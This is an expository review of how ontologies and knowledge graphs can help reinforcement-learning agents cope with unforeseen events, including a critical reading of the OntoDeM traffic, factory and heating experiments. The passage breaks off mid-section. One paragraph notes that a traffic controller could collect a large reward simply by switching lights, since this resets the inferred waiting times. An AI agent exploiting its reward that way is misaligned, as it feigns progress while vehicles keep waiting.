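# Ontologies as symbolic knowledge for reinforcement-learning agents facing unforeseen events

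## Reinforcement learning, ontologies and kinds of unforeseen event

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that observes an environment and acts on it, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An ontology records what people already know about a domain as a formal description of its classes, properties, relations and rules, from which a program can draw inferences. A common reason to combine the two is that a learning agent has little basis for choosing an action in an unforeseen event, one that its training did not contain. For example, a traffic-signal controller that has never encountered an ambulance has not learned how to respond to one. With an ontology, it could infer that an ambulance is an emergency vehicle and should therefore go first.

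### A traffic signal as a learning agent

Ghanadbashi (2024), in *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments*, sets up the controller of a junction's traffic lights as a reinforcement-learning agent. The state, a description of the junction at one moment, holds the colour of the light and how long it has shown, the queue and the number of vehicles in each lane (both as fractions of the lane's capacity), and the type, position and waiting time of the vehicles. A vehicle counts as waiting while it moves at less than 0.1 metres per second. The agent has two actions, Keep and Switch, and in one of the thesis's simulations it picks between them every five seconds. The reward compares the total waiting time $W$ of all vehicles at two successive steps:

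$$R_t = W_t - W_{t+1}$$

A fall from 240 seconds to 210 earns the agent 30, and a rise of the same size costs it 30.

States, actions and rewards are parts of a Markov decision process, the standard formalism of the field. It also needs a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is its rule for choosing an action, given what it observes; here it amounts to a probability of Keep and of Switch for each state of the junction. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, each discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

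$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) gives the effective horizon as $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100 steps, or a little over eight minutes at this junction, which is long enough for the benefit of a shorter queue to outweigh the few seconds lost to a yellow light when the signal switches. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it is two steps, or ten seconds, and the benefit the agent counts may never outweigh that lost time.

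All this assumes that the agent observes the full state, which it does not at a real junction. The usual sensor is a loop detector in the road surface, which registers vehicles at a single point. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) points out that such a detector cannot measure a whole queue or the traffic about to arrive. Other systems rely on radios in the vehicles. The controller in *Using Reinforcement Learning with Partial Vehicle Detection for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (2018) has to reduce delay for all vehicles but receives data only from those with radios. The junction is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an observation function determines what the agent receives in each state, and different states can produce the same observation. For example, three cars in a lane look the same as three cars and an ambulance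 without a radio, though the two states call for different actions. An agent can reduce the ambiguity by remembering earlier observations. Ideally it would maintain a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a belief state contains everything an optimal policy needs but is "wildly intractable" to compute.

### Why a policy gives little guidance outside its training

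The reason is easiest to see in Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field. The agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, its estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step it adjusts one of these numbers, by a rule that Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, set out in their survey of the field:

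$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how much the new experience counts. The update changes only the value of the state-action pair that the agent has just tried. A state the agent has never visited keeps its initial values, so the action that looks best there depends only on those values.

Modern agents replace the table with a neural network, which produces estimates for unvisited states by extending patterns it found in visited ones. These estimates are often sound, since a queue of eleven cars is much like a queue of ten. But training corrected the network only on states that occurred, so its estimates for other states are unchecked. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which policies perform badly in slightly altered versions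 of their training environment, and often fail when only the random seed that sets the starting conditions is new. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports systematic failures even on simplified variants of the training tasks, for both symbolic and deep agents, so using symbols does not by itself solve the problem.

The junction controller also has a problem that more experience would not fix. Its reward adds up waiting time over all vehicles and gives an ambulance's time the same weight as any other vehicle's. Although the state includes vehicle type, a controller that encountered ambulances every day would still learn to treat them as cars, because the reward does not distinguish them. So in an unforeseen event, an agent may lack knowledge of what will happen, a statement of what it should aim for, or both.

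### An ontology of the same junction

An ontology for the junction starts from classes such as Vehicle, Road and Signal. Subclass relations arrange them in a class hierarchy: every Ambulance is an EmergencyVehicle, and every EmergencyVehicle is a Vehicle. Properties connect things to one another or to values, for example a vehicle to the road it is on. Individuals are the particular things, such as the vehicle that has just arrived. An ontology together with the facts currently held about individuals makes up a knowledge base. A very small one might contain these statements:

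```
Ambulance         subClassOf      EmergencyVehicle
EmergencyVehicle  subClassOf      Vehicle
v17               type            Ambulance
v17               isOn            NorthRoad
NorthRoad         isRegulatedBy   Signal3
NorthRoad         hasPhase        Red
```

Each line is a triple of subject, property and object, the form in which the Resource Description Framework (RDF) expresses facts. A large store of such triples with few rules is usually called a knowledge graph. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) builds on RDF and adds richer logical statements about classes, for instance that no vehicle is also a road, or that every signal has exactly one controller. For if-then rules with variables, engineers often turn to the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL), which marks variables with a question mark. A rule for emergency vehicles could read:

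```
EmergencyVehicle(?v), isOn(?v, ?r), isRegulatedBy(?r, ?s), hasPhase(?r, Red)
   -> nextAction(?s, Switch)
```

In words: if an emergency vehicle is on a road whose signal shows red, the signal's next action is to switch. This simplifies a rule from Ghanadbashi's thesis, which compares two roads and requires the vehicles on both to be stationary. The fuller rule also states outright that the two roads are different. It has to, because OWL does not assume that two names refer to two things. (Ghanadbashi makes "ambulance" a value of a vehicle's type, where the example here makes it a class. The inference comes out much the same.)

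A reasoner is a program that derives new facts from the facts and rules in a knowledge base. It can work forward from the facts or backward from a goal. In forward chaining, it takes the facts that v17 is an Ambulance and that every Ambulance is an EmergencyVehicle, and adds the fact that v17 is an EmergencyVehicle. The rule did not apply before this step because the knowledge base contained no statement that v17 was an EmergencyVehicle. Now all four of the rule's conditions hold, with v17 for ?v, NorthRoad for ?r and Signal3 for ?s, and the reasoner concludes that Signal3 should switch.

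Backward chaining starts from a question, here whether Signal3 should switch. The reasoner looks for a rule with that conclusion and turns the rule's conditions into smaller questions. It first checks whether Signal3 regulates a road that shows red, and finds NorthRoad. It then checks whether there is an emergency vehicle on NorthRoad, and finds v17, which is an emergency vehicle according to the class hierarchy. Forward chaining suits a controller that should react to any sensor input, though it may derive many unneeded facts. Backward chaining does only the work needed to answer one question, but someone has to think of that question first.

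Both procedures begin with the triple that classifies v17 as an ambulance, which in practice is the hardest to obtain. It requires turning a camera image or a radio message into the symbol "Ambulance", a step known as grounding. If grounding fails, even a sensible rule will not fire.

### What the knowledge base leaves out

Databases and most classical planning programs normally use the closed-world assumption, under which a statement that is absent is taken to be false. For example, if a railway timetable lists no train at 3:15, there is no train then. OWL uses the open-world assumption, under which anything the knowledge base neither states nor implies is unknown. If the knowledge base contains no triple about an ambulance on EastRoad, an OWL reasoner will not conclude that EastRoad is free of ambulances.

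This reading suits an agent with poor sensors better, because failing to detect a vehicle is only weak evidence that no vehicle is there. But it also makes some natural rules awkward to use. Ghanadbashi illustrates inference with a rule that applies when no vehicles are waiting in any other direction. Under the open-world assumption, a reasoner cannot establish that condition from an empty list of waiting vehicles. The engineer has to supply a positive fact instead, such as a measured queue length of zero in every other lane, and that measurement comes from the same loop detectors that miss part of the queue.

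In the literature on unforeseen events, "open world" also describes an environment in which the agent does not know every relevant concept in advance. This looser sense implies nothing about how a reasoner treats missing facts, so an agent built for such an environment may well reason under the closed-world assumption.

### Relational reinforcement learning

The idea of giving a learning agent objects and relations is older than OWL. In 2001 Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens proposed relational reinforcement learning, in which the policy consists of logical rules with variables. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) gives an example from the blocks world, a standard toy problem of stacking and unstacking: if block X is on some block Y and X is at the top of its pile, move X to the floor. The rule names no particular block, so it applies to blocks the agent has never handled. According to *Symbolic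 Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the original tests covered only three specific goals, each with its own policy, and showed some generalisation between worlds of 3 and 10 blocks. Engineers could already supply background facts and rules, such as a definition of what it means for one block to be above another, as *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces later work that recast the Markov decision process itself in terms of relations (Guestrin and colleagues in 2003) and of objects (Diuk and colleagues in 2008). *Accelerating reinforcement learning by reusing abstract policies*, by Bergamo, Matos and colleagues, illustrates the advantage of the relational form with a symmetrical map of six locations. If an agent has learned to reach the circle at one end and the goal moves to the circle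 at the other end, it must relearn all its values, whereas a rule such as "if a connected location is a circle, go there" still works unchanged. Ontologies mainly add to this line of work a shared, standardised way to write down the background knowledge, with a class hierarchy at its centre.

### Five kinds of unforeseen event

Researchers have classified unforeseen events mostly by the part of the world that changes. SAIL-ON, a programme on open-world novelty run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used a hierarchy of eight levels, which *NovPhy* (2023) lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a grid-world platform for testing how agents handle novelty, distinguishes changes to the layout, the entities, the recipes for making things, the available actions, and the effects and costs of actions.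 These schemes help testers cover a wide range of changes. For judging what an ontology can contribute, it is more useful to sort events by the knowledge needed to handle them. The five kinds are then missing or corrupted readings, a new object of a known class, a rare event covered by a rule, changed dynamics, and something for which no concept exists.

When readings are missing or corrupted, the environment may be normal and only the agent's observations faulty, for example because a detector has failed or a radio message has arrived late. An ontology can relate the missing quantity to others that the agent still observes. Ghanadbashi's model, OntoDeM, for instance, estimates a stationary vehicle's unknown waiting time as the time for which the current light has been showing. This estimate is poor for a vehicle that has only just stopped. Rules of this kind also cannot reveal a vehicle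 that is entirely absent from the knowledge base.

Suppose that the sensors work and the city introduces a motorcycle ambulance. The learned policy receives an unfamiliar combination of features, perhaps closest to those of an ordinary motorcycle. In the ontology, one new triple makes the vehicle a subclass of Ambulance, so it inherits everything that holds of ambulances, including the switching rule. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) formalises some novelties this way, as edits to a type hierarchy that add a type or change what a type descends from. The benefit depends on classifying the new type correctly and on the inherited properties being true of it. A motorcycle ambulance can often get past a queue that would block a van, so the rule inherited from Ambulance may stop the cross traffic unnecessarily.

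A rare event covered by a rule is the most favourable case. If no ambulance appeared in training but the knowledge base contains a rule for one waiting at a red light, the agent can respond correctly the first time, without any learning. However, its response is only as good as the rule. The rule above works for a single ambulance, but if a second one waits on the cross street, the switch turns that street's light red, the rule fires again, and the lights change back.

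Changed dynamics are harder to handle. On an icy morning the same vehicles stand in the same lanes and Switch still changes the lights, but the queue takes twice as long to clear. The transition function has changed without changing any symbol in the knowledge base. An engineer could add a class for icy roads and a rule that lengthens the green phase, but the event would then be a rare one covered by a rule rather than an unforeseen one. Without such a rule, the ontology can still record what an action should achieve, so that the agent notices when the result does not match. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that works this way. When the expected effects of an action fail to appear, the agent starts a reinforcement learner to find a way round the obstacle. It still has to learn the new transition probabilities from experience, and in the meantime rules that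 encode the old dynamics continue to fire.

The remaining events are those for which the ontology has no specific concept, such as a street parade when the ontology lists only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Ghanadbashi's junction ontology has a very broad class, Event, for anything that could affect traffic. A reasoner could place the parade there, but it could infer almost nothing from that, least of all what the lights should do. The difference between these events and new objects of known classes is therefore one of degree, because almost anything fits under some class, and the more general the class, the less the agent can infer. An ontology might still supply a cautious default for poorly classified things, such as a fixed timing plan or a call to a human operator. But the agent would need a reliable sign that nothing more specific fits, and under the open-world assumption, failing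 to prove that the parade is a truck does not show that it isn't one. An image classifier with only vehicle labels may also label the leading float a truck, and the agent will then apply the rules for trucks.

### Novel to whom?

SAIL-ON defined a novel situation as one that violates implicit or explicit assumptions in the agent's model of the world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) calls this definition good but notes that it is broad. NovelGym defines novelty more exactly in relation to the agent. An aspect of the world is novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it, or cannot derive it from its current knowledge. Something novel for one agent may therefore be familiar to another. It may also be irrelevant, as the height of a lamp is to a robot vacuum cleaner's task in an example from Goel and colleagues. Novelty also differs from surprise.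 *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) reserves "surprise" for something improbable in its context. Forty cars at the junction at three in the morning would be surprising but not novel.

Read literally, the "or" makes the first ambulance novel even for an agent whose ontology contains the switching rule, because that agent has never experienced one. The earlier *RAPid-Learn* paper, from an overlapping group, counts something as novel only if the agent can derive it neither from its knowledge nor from its previous experience. By that standard, the first ambulance is novel for a purely learned agent but not for one whose ontology has a rule covering it.

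The two wordings describe the same facts under different labels. An event covered by a rule is new to the learner, but the engineer who wrote the rule foresaw it. Ghanadbashi's traffic tests, for example, treat ambulances, fuel trucks and trailers as unforeseen entities, although the junction ontology lists all three by name. A hybrid agent, which combines a learned policy with explicit symbolic knowledge, may well beat a purely learned agent in such a test. That result would show how much the engineer's foresight helped, which can be a great deal. It would not show how the agent handles events the engineer did not think of, which is what most readers would understand by "unforeseen". Goel and colleagues make a similar point about comparisons in general, that the tester has to control for differences in what the agents know and perceive.

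### Generalisation, adaptation and sample efficiency

"Handles unforeseen events better" can mean at least three things. Generalisation is performing well in a new situation without further training in it. Kirk and colleagues study the strict form, zero-shot generalisation, which allows no further training in the test environment and no data from it. Adaptation is recovering performance through further experience of the new situation. Sample efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given performance, both in the original training and in the recovery.

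Suppose roadworks close a lane at the junction. One controller loses a tenth of its performance and never improves. Another performs very badly at first, but after a week of further learning is as good as before. A third does just as badly and recovers just as slowly, but needed only a tenth of the data for its original training. The first generalises best, the second adapts, and the third is the most sample-efficient in its original training. The best choice for a city depends on how much damage a week of poor control does. For an ambulance at a red light, only generalisation helps, because the event is over before the controller could learn from it.

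NovelGym has separate measures for these, including the drop in success rate immediately after the change, the time the agent takes to adapt, and its success rate once it has adapted. A small immediate drop is informative only if the agent scored well before the change. Kirk and colleagues describe the same problem with the similar gap between training and test scores, which is zero for an agent that performs at chance in both.

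Published claims are often less precise. Yu and colleagues sort the literature on knowledge in reinforcement learning by aim, with separate headings for efficiency and generalisation, but under generalisation they also include methods that learn a series of related tasks quickly, which is adaptation. Ghanadbashi promises a way to handle unforeseen situations on the fly, but the thesis's results for a simulated district of Dublin are averages over more than 300 training runs, in traffic that already contained the special vehicles. These averages are evidence of how well and how fast the agents learned with those vehicles present, but only indirect evidence of how they would handle a first encounter.

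Sample efficiency measures how much training an agent needs, but not the work of writing any symbolic knowledge it starts with. In NovelGym, the purely learned agents trained for four million steps before the experimenters changed anything, while the hybrid agents began with a written description of the task's objects, actions and effects.

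## Inferring missing facts about the current situation

A learned policy and a hand-written rule both depend on the facts they receive. If a controller has no record of how long a vehicle has waited, neither can take the wait into account. An ontology can therefore be used to complete or correct the observation before it reaches the learner, without changing the learning algorithm.

OntoDeM (short for "ontology-enhanced decision-making"), the model Ghanadbashi proposes, starts with this step. In three stages, the agent uses the ontology to improve its observation, then to select or create a goal with a matching reward, and finally to exclude or favour particular actions. Engineers choose the methods that suit an application, and none of the thesis's case studies uses them all.

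### Five ways to change an observation

The agent must first express its sensor data in the ontology's terms, so that a number from a detector becomes, for example, the queue length of the northbound lane. OntoDeM does this with the Semantic Sensor Network ontology, a standard vocabulary for sensors and what they measure. Five methods can then alter the result: abstraction, expansion, augmentation, masking and sampling.

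Abstraction replaces a suspicious value with an average from a broader class. If the detector returns an implausible queue length at 7:00 on a Saturday, the agent moves up from the exact time to the class "morning" and substitutes the average queue length from earlier Saturday mornings. Expansion adds concepts that the ontology contains but the observation lacks, such as congestion, which the agent can work out from traffic flow and speed. No case study in the thesis tests expansion. Augmentation uses rules to infer a value when a sensor reading is missing or wrong.

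Masking removes information. The agent compares each observed concept with the concepts attached to an action, and ignores those whose similarity falls below a threshold. The thesis builds its similarity score from several nested formulas, but they simplify. If the action's concept has $n_N$ neighbouring concepts and $n_F$ properties, and the observed concept shares $k_N$ and $k_F$ of them, the score is

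$$\mathrm{Sim} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{k_N}{n_N} + \frac{k_F}{n_F}}$$

Even a perfect match scores only about 0.71, so a threshold of 0.8 would mask everything. In one case study, an agent assigns computing tasks from phones and laptops to nearby servers, using written rules to mask each device's type, database and operating system but keep its location. This makes learning easier in normal conditions, but an unforeseen event can make a masked detail relevant. If a faulty update crashes every device with one operating system, an agent that has masked the operating system cannot find the pattern.

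Sampling takes more readings of the things that matter most. To decide what matters, OntoDeM computes a weight for each concept $c$:

$$iw(c) = \frac{1}{|M(c)|}\sum_{m \in M(c)} iw(m)$$

Here $M(c)$ is the set of the concept's relationships, and $iw(m)$ is the importance an engineer assigned to relationship $m$. In Ghanadbashi's example, an ambulance has stopped at the junction. Its type (emergency) has a weight of 0.8, its length (medium) 0.6 and its position (stationary) 0.7, so the ambulance's weight is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 = 0.7.

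Averaging reduces the influence of the one property that makes an ambulance special. Suppose an ordinary car of the same length is also stationary, and its type has a weight of 0.5. The car's weight is then 0.6, and out of 13 readings the ambulance gets seven and the car six. Adding another property with a low weight would lower the ambulance's weight, although the ambulance would be just as urgent. Extra readings reduce only random errors, so they don't help when a radio message is five seconds late.

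### Inferring a waiting time

Augmentation is the method that relies most directly on a reasoner. An example is OntoDeM's rule for estimating a stationary vehicle's unknown waiting time from the current phase of the lights. Without the conditions that identify the junction and its controller, it reads:

```
Vehicle(?a), isOn(?a, ?l), consistOf(?r, ?l), isRegulatedBy(?r, ?i),
hasPosition(?a, Stationary), hasElapsedTime(?i, ?e)
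   -> hasWaitingTime(?a, ?e)
```

Suppose v23 is stationary in a lane of a road that the signal regulates, and the current phase began 40 seconds ago. All the conditions hold when ?a is v23 and ?e is 40, so the reasoner adds the fact that v23 has waited 40 seconds.

The estimate is exact only if v23 stopped just as the phase began. If cars arrive at a steady rate during a red light, their average wait is half the elapsed time, so the rule gives twice the true average. The estimate is too low for a vehicle that failed to get through on the last green. It is also too low at a junction with many phases, because a lane can stay red through several of them while the rule counts only the latest. The signals in Ghanadbashi's simulation of central Dublin have between three and six phases.

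The rule's worst error occurs when the lights change. The elapsed time resets to zero, and so does the estimated wait of a car that has stood for 90 seconds and has not yet moved. Since the reward is the fall in total waiting time, a controller that computed the reward from inferred times could get a large reward just by switching the lights, without letting any cars through. If a controller can track vehicles from one step to the next, starting a timer when each vehicle stops would work better. The rule's advantage is that it needs only the current observation.

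The rule also adds no new measurement, because the observation already includes the elapsed time of the phase and the vehicle's position, which a neural network could in principle learn to combine. The rule supplies an estimate where the policy expects a waiting time, from the first step of training or from the moment a sensor fails. That may speed up learning or prevent a bad decision. But a fixed rule always gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot distinguish two states that produce identical observations.

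### Inferred facts in a simulated factory

The traffic experiments combine augmentation with changes to goals and actions, which makes the effect of augmentation alone hard to isolate. A job-shop scheduling simulation gives a cleaner test. *An Ontology-Based Augmented Observation for Decision-Making in Partially Observable Environments* (Ghanadbashi, Zarchini and Golpayegani, 2023) first reported it, and the thesis includes it as a case study. Orders arrive at a factory with eight machines, and the agent chooses which machine processes each one. Its reward is the machines' average utilisation, roughly the share of their available time spent working.

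The baseline agent learns by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The second agent uses the same algorithm with inferred facts. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, with ten runs in each setting. Three new orders arrived per step under light load and six under heavy load. The experimenters corrupted one kind of reading at a time and gave the second agent a rule to infer the true value. The table shows the average change relative to TRPO alone.

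| Inferred fact | Simulated sensor error | Rule | Utilisation | Orders processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A full machine appears free in 0.5% or 1% of cases | Free if the orders in its buffers number fewer than its capacity | +19% | +22% |
| Status | Failures of four machines do not register | Failed if its last breakdown began after its last process | +8% | +15% |
| Working time | A number between 0 and 4 distorts the reading for two machines | The sum of the processing times of the orders now at the machine | +24% | +38% |

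The gains for capacity and working time are unlikely to be due to chance. Ghanadbashi used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the runs of both agents together and checks whether one agent's runs tend to rank higher. All 12 comparisons gave a p-value below 0.003. In seven of them it was 0.000011, the value that results when all ten runs of one agent rank above all ten of the other. The thesis lists no p-values for status, where the gain in utilisation was 10% under light load and 6% under heavy load.

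The source of the gains is less clear. The capacity error makes a full machine look free, but the published rule can only establish that a machine is free. To correct the error, the program must also treat a machine as full whenever the rule does not fire. This is closed-world reasoning, which OWL does not provide by itself. It is safe here because the simulation leaves the buffer counts intact. Even so, the effect is surprisingly large. With errors in 1% of cases and a heavy load, the rule raised utilisation by 36%.

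The status rule can be wrong after a repair. Until the machine starts another order, its last breakdown is more recent than its last process, so the rule still classifies it as failed. If its input buffer is empty and the agent avoids machines classified as failed, it may never receive the order that would correct its status. This could be one reason for the smaller gain. Ghanadbashi and colleagues suggest another, that capacity and working time matter more to the choice of machine.

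The working-time rule computes a slightly different quantity from the reading it replaces. The original variable is the machine's total processing time so far. The rule adds up the processing times of orders now at the machine, including some not yet started, and leaves out orders that have left. The result is closer to the machine's current workload, which may well be more useful to a scheduler. If so, part of the 38% gain comes from a better input variable and would have appeared even with perfect sensors. A run of plain TRPO on clean data would have helped separate the two effects, but the reported scenarios do not include one.

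In all three cases, the observation already contained the data the rule needed, such as buffer counts, the times of the last breakdown and last process, and the processing times of orders. The inference works because the sensors are redundant and the noise affects only one of two related readings. The sensor errors were also present throughout training, so the agents faced nothing new during evaluation. Ghanadbashi and colleagues say that the generalisation of their method "is not tested so far".

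### Replacing suspicious temperatures

The heating experiments in Ghanadbashi's thesis come closer to testing generalisation. The agent sets a building's heating power between 0 and 11,000 watts. It loses reward for the cost of energy and for the squared difference between the indoor temperature and the middle of the desired range. Ghanadbashi trained it for 1,000 episodes on clean data and then corrupted some temperature readings. OntoDeM replaced each corrupted value with an average of past readings of the same class, which was either a part of the day (morning, afternoon, evening or night) or a type of day (working day or weekend).

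One test used the trained agent without further training, on temperatures from 2018 and 2019. Another first trained it for five more short episodes on noisy data, and used temperatures from 2016 and 2017. Each test was run with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). PPO keeps its policy updates small, much as TRPO does, while DDPG stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The figures below are changes relative to the same algorithm without OntoDeM, averaged over two noise levels and both kinds of class, with ten runs in each setting.

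| Algorithm | Extra training on noisy data | Time outside desired range | Squared temperature error | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | −6% | −31% | +15% |
| DDPG | No | +5% | −3% | +13% |
| PPO | Yes | −32% | −64% | +23% |
| DDPG | Yes | −10% | −52% | +27% |

Without extra training, DDPG kept the building outside the desired range 3% to 6% longer in all four settings, and each difference was statistically significant. Its squared temperature error also rose by 3% at the low noise level, but fell by 7% to 9% at the high one. Total reward still increased. Since the reward subtracts only temperature error and energy cost, the agent must have saved energy at the low noise level while controlling the temperature slightly worse. Occupants might object to that trade even if the building owner accepted it. The thesis's summary reports a 6% to 32% reduction in time outside the range,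 which leaves out DDPG's increase. For PPO at the low noise level, the small reduction in time outside the range was not significant (p = 0.87). With extra training, every measure improved significantly for both algorithms.

Ghanadbashi gives the noise levels as 0.02% and 0.05% of the temperature data, or one reading in 5,000 and one in 2,000. So few bad readings seem unlikely to account for the 38% difference in squared error that PPO showed at the higher noise level without extra training. Either the errors were enormous, or the figures are fractions mislabelled as percentages and mean 2% and 5%.

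The results suggest that the gain came from removing wild values and that the ontology's classes contributed little. The weather does not depend on whether it is a working day, so an average over all working days is little better than an average over all days. Yet in the test without extra training, types of day worked about as well as parts of the day. For PPO, squared error fell by 24% and 38% at the two noise levels with types of day, and by 22% and 38% with parts of the day. The thesis compares OntoDeM only with agents that accept the bad values, and not with the obvious alternative, an agent that reuses its last good reading. Outdoor temperature changes slowly, so that reading would usually be closer to the true temperature than an average that mixes January mornings with July ones.

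In the test without extra training, the improvement is, in a limited sense, both generalisation and the repair of noisy data. The policy had never trained on faulty readings, and the whole system coped better with them because the repair made the policy's input resemble what it had seen in training. This is some evidence of zero-shot generalisation to a faulty sensor. However, the weather and the building behaved as usual, and neither the heating nor the factory experiments show that inferred facts help an agent when the environment itself behaves in a new way.

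### When the unusual reading is true

Abstraction may even make such events harder to handle. It treats a reading far from what the agent expects as noise, but a real rare event can produce the same kind of reading. If an accident leaves 40 cars in a lane that normally holds seven at that hour, the agent replaces the 40 with a number near seven and leaves the lights on their usual pattern. Likewise, if the boiler fails overnight and the indoor temperature falls to 8°C, an average over previous nights would hide the failure.

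How often this happens depends on how common faults are compared with real events. If a detector falsely reports a very long queue once in 2,000 readings, and accidents cause one equally often, then half of the extreme readings are true, and abstraction deletes all of those true readings. If faults are ten times as common as accidents, ten out of eleven replacements are correct, but the harm from the one wrong replacement may still outweigh the benefit of the ten correct ones.

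An engineer could reduce the risk by checking other evidence before replacing a value. A fault may last for one reading, whereas a queue of 40 cars persists and eventually reaches the next detector upstream. An ontology is well suited to this check because it can record which detectors cover connected stretches of road. The agent could also pass on both the raw reading and the estimate, and flag that they disagree. OntoDeM's published procedure overwrites the value without taking either step. A large change in what the agent observes can also be its cue to form a new goal, and abstraction may remove that cue if it comes first.

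### A knowledge graph as extra input

An engineer can also give the learner part of a knowledge graph and let it learn which parts are useful, instead of correcting individual values. Wardenga, Kovriguina and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Injection for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent looks for keys, opens doors and avoids lava. They wrote an ontology of the objects, their states and the possible actions, and a program that turns each grid into a graph. The graphs had 84 to 775 nodes.

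A neural network takes numbers as input, so the experimenters used TransE to represent every entity and relation in the graph as a vector. TransE adjusts the vectors so that, for each triple, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the object's. At every step, the program finds the agent's current cell in the graph and retrieves related entities, either the nearest ones in the vector space or those along a random walk through the graph. It then appends their vectors to the observation, and a deep Q-network (DQN), the neural version of Q-learning, learns from the combined input.

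Across seven environments with ten random seeds each, agents with the graph needed on average about half as many training steps as a plain DQN to reach the highest reward, and a third as many in the hardest environments. Wardenga and colleagues tuned the training settings only for the plain DQN, which if anything favoured it.

However, the agents had different information. MiniGrid normally shows an agent only a restricted area in front of it, whereas the graph describes the entire grid, including the position and state of every object. The retrieved vectors can therefore include information about things the agent cannot see. The program builds the graph from an array that lists the content, state and colour of each cell, so a natural control would be a DQN that receives this array directly. Without that control, there is no way to tell whether the agents benefited from the graph's structure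 or only from having more information about the grid.

Vectors also lack some of what makes an ontology useful in an unforeseen event. An explicit rule for ambulances applies to a new vehicle as soon as the knowledge base classifies it as an ambulance, but TransE learns a separate vector for each entity, so a new entity has no vector until the model is retrained. TransE also handles relations with several objects poorly. If a room has two doors, the room's vector plus the vector for "has door" must lie close to both doors' vectors, which pushes those vectors together even if one door is locked and the other open.

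### Remembering facts that are out of sight

An agent can build a graph from its own observations, without a complete map, and use it to remember what it can no longer see. *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) tests such an agent in RoomKG, a simulated building of 49 rooms. The agent observes only the room it is in. At each of 100 steps, it answers a question such as "where is Sarah?", earning one point if it is correct, and may move to a neighbouring room. People and some objects move by fixed rules, and some inner walls open and close on a schedule.

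The agent stores each observed fact as a triple and records when it added the fact, when it last used it and how often it has recalled it. Long-term memory holds at most 512 facts. Suppose the agent saw Sarah in the living room at step 4 and in the kitchen at step 10, and has recalled the older fact five times. Choosing the most recently added fact gives "kitchen", while choosing the most frequently used fact gives "living room". If Sarah has moved, only the first answer is right. Worse, when memory is full, deleting the least-used fact would discard the kitchen fact.

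Kim and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to choose among such rules. At each step, one network picks one of three rules for answering, another picks one of three for exploring, and a third picks one of three for forgetting. That gives 27 combinations. The purely learned agents in the comparison had no explicit memory graph and chose directly among 245 combinations of an answer and a move. All the learning agents trained for 200 episodes. On the test set, the average scores over five seeds were:

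| Agent | Correct answers out of 100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Purely learned, recurrent network (LSTM) | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| Purely learned, Transformer | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Memory graph, rules picked at random | 46.3 | 1.5 |
| Memory graph, rules picked by the best learned selector | 47.3 | 1.0 |

Nearly all of the advantage came with the memory graph and its ready-made search procedures. The best learned selector beat random selection by one point, which could easily be chance with five seeds. The purely learned agents had a much harder task, since they had to discover in 20,000 steps how to store a location and name it later. Their low scores show that this is hard to learn quickly, but not how they would do with far more training. The test also contained little that was new, since it kept the same building and patterns of movement and changed only the order of the questions. Kim and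 colleagues acknowledge that their results cover a single family of environments with deterministic dynamics.

Unlike the waiting-time rule, memory can distinguish two situations that look identical at the moment, because it keeps earlier measurements. However, stored facts go out of date. If Sarah leaves the kitchen while the agent is elsewhere, the triple that places her there stays in memory unchanged, and its date is the only sign that it may no longer be true. At the end of one test run, the agent's memory held 16 facts about static objects and 6 about moving ones, when the building contained 18 of each.

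## Treating unfamiliar objects as members of known classes

Even a complete and accurate observation gives a policy little guidance if it contains an object that never appeared in training. For example, an agent that tidies a house may have learned to put apples in the fridge but never have encountered an orange. If it has a class hierarchy in which apples and oranges are both fruit, it can learn what to do with fruit and apply that to the orange.

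### From a class hierarchy to a state abstraction

Replacing objects by their classes is a form of state abstraction, a mapping that treats several distinct states as one. Höpner, Tiddi and van Hoof (2022), in *Leveraging class abstraction for commonsense reinforcement learning via residual policy gradient methods*, build such mappings automatically from public knowledge graphs. They describe a state as the set of things in it, and arrange those things in a tree with specific objects at the bottom and the class "entity" at the top. Let $L$ be the depth of the whole tree. Step $i$ of the abstraction then replaces whatever is at the lowest remaining depth:

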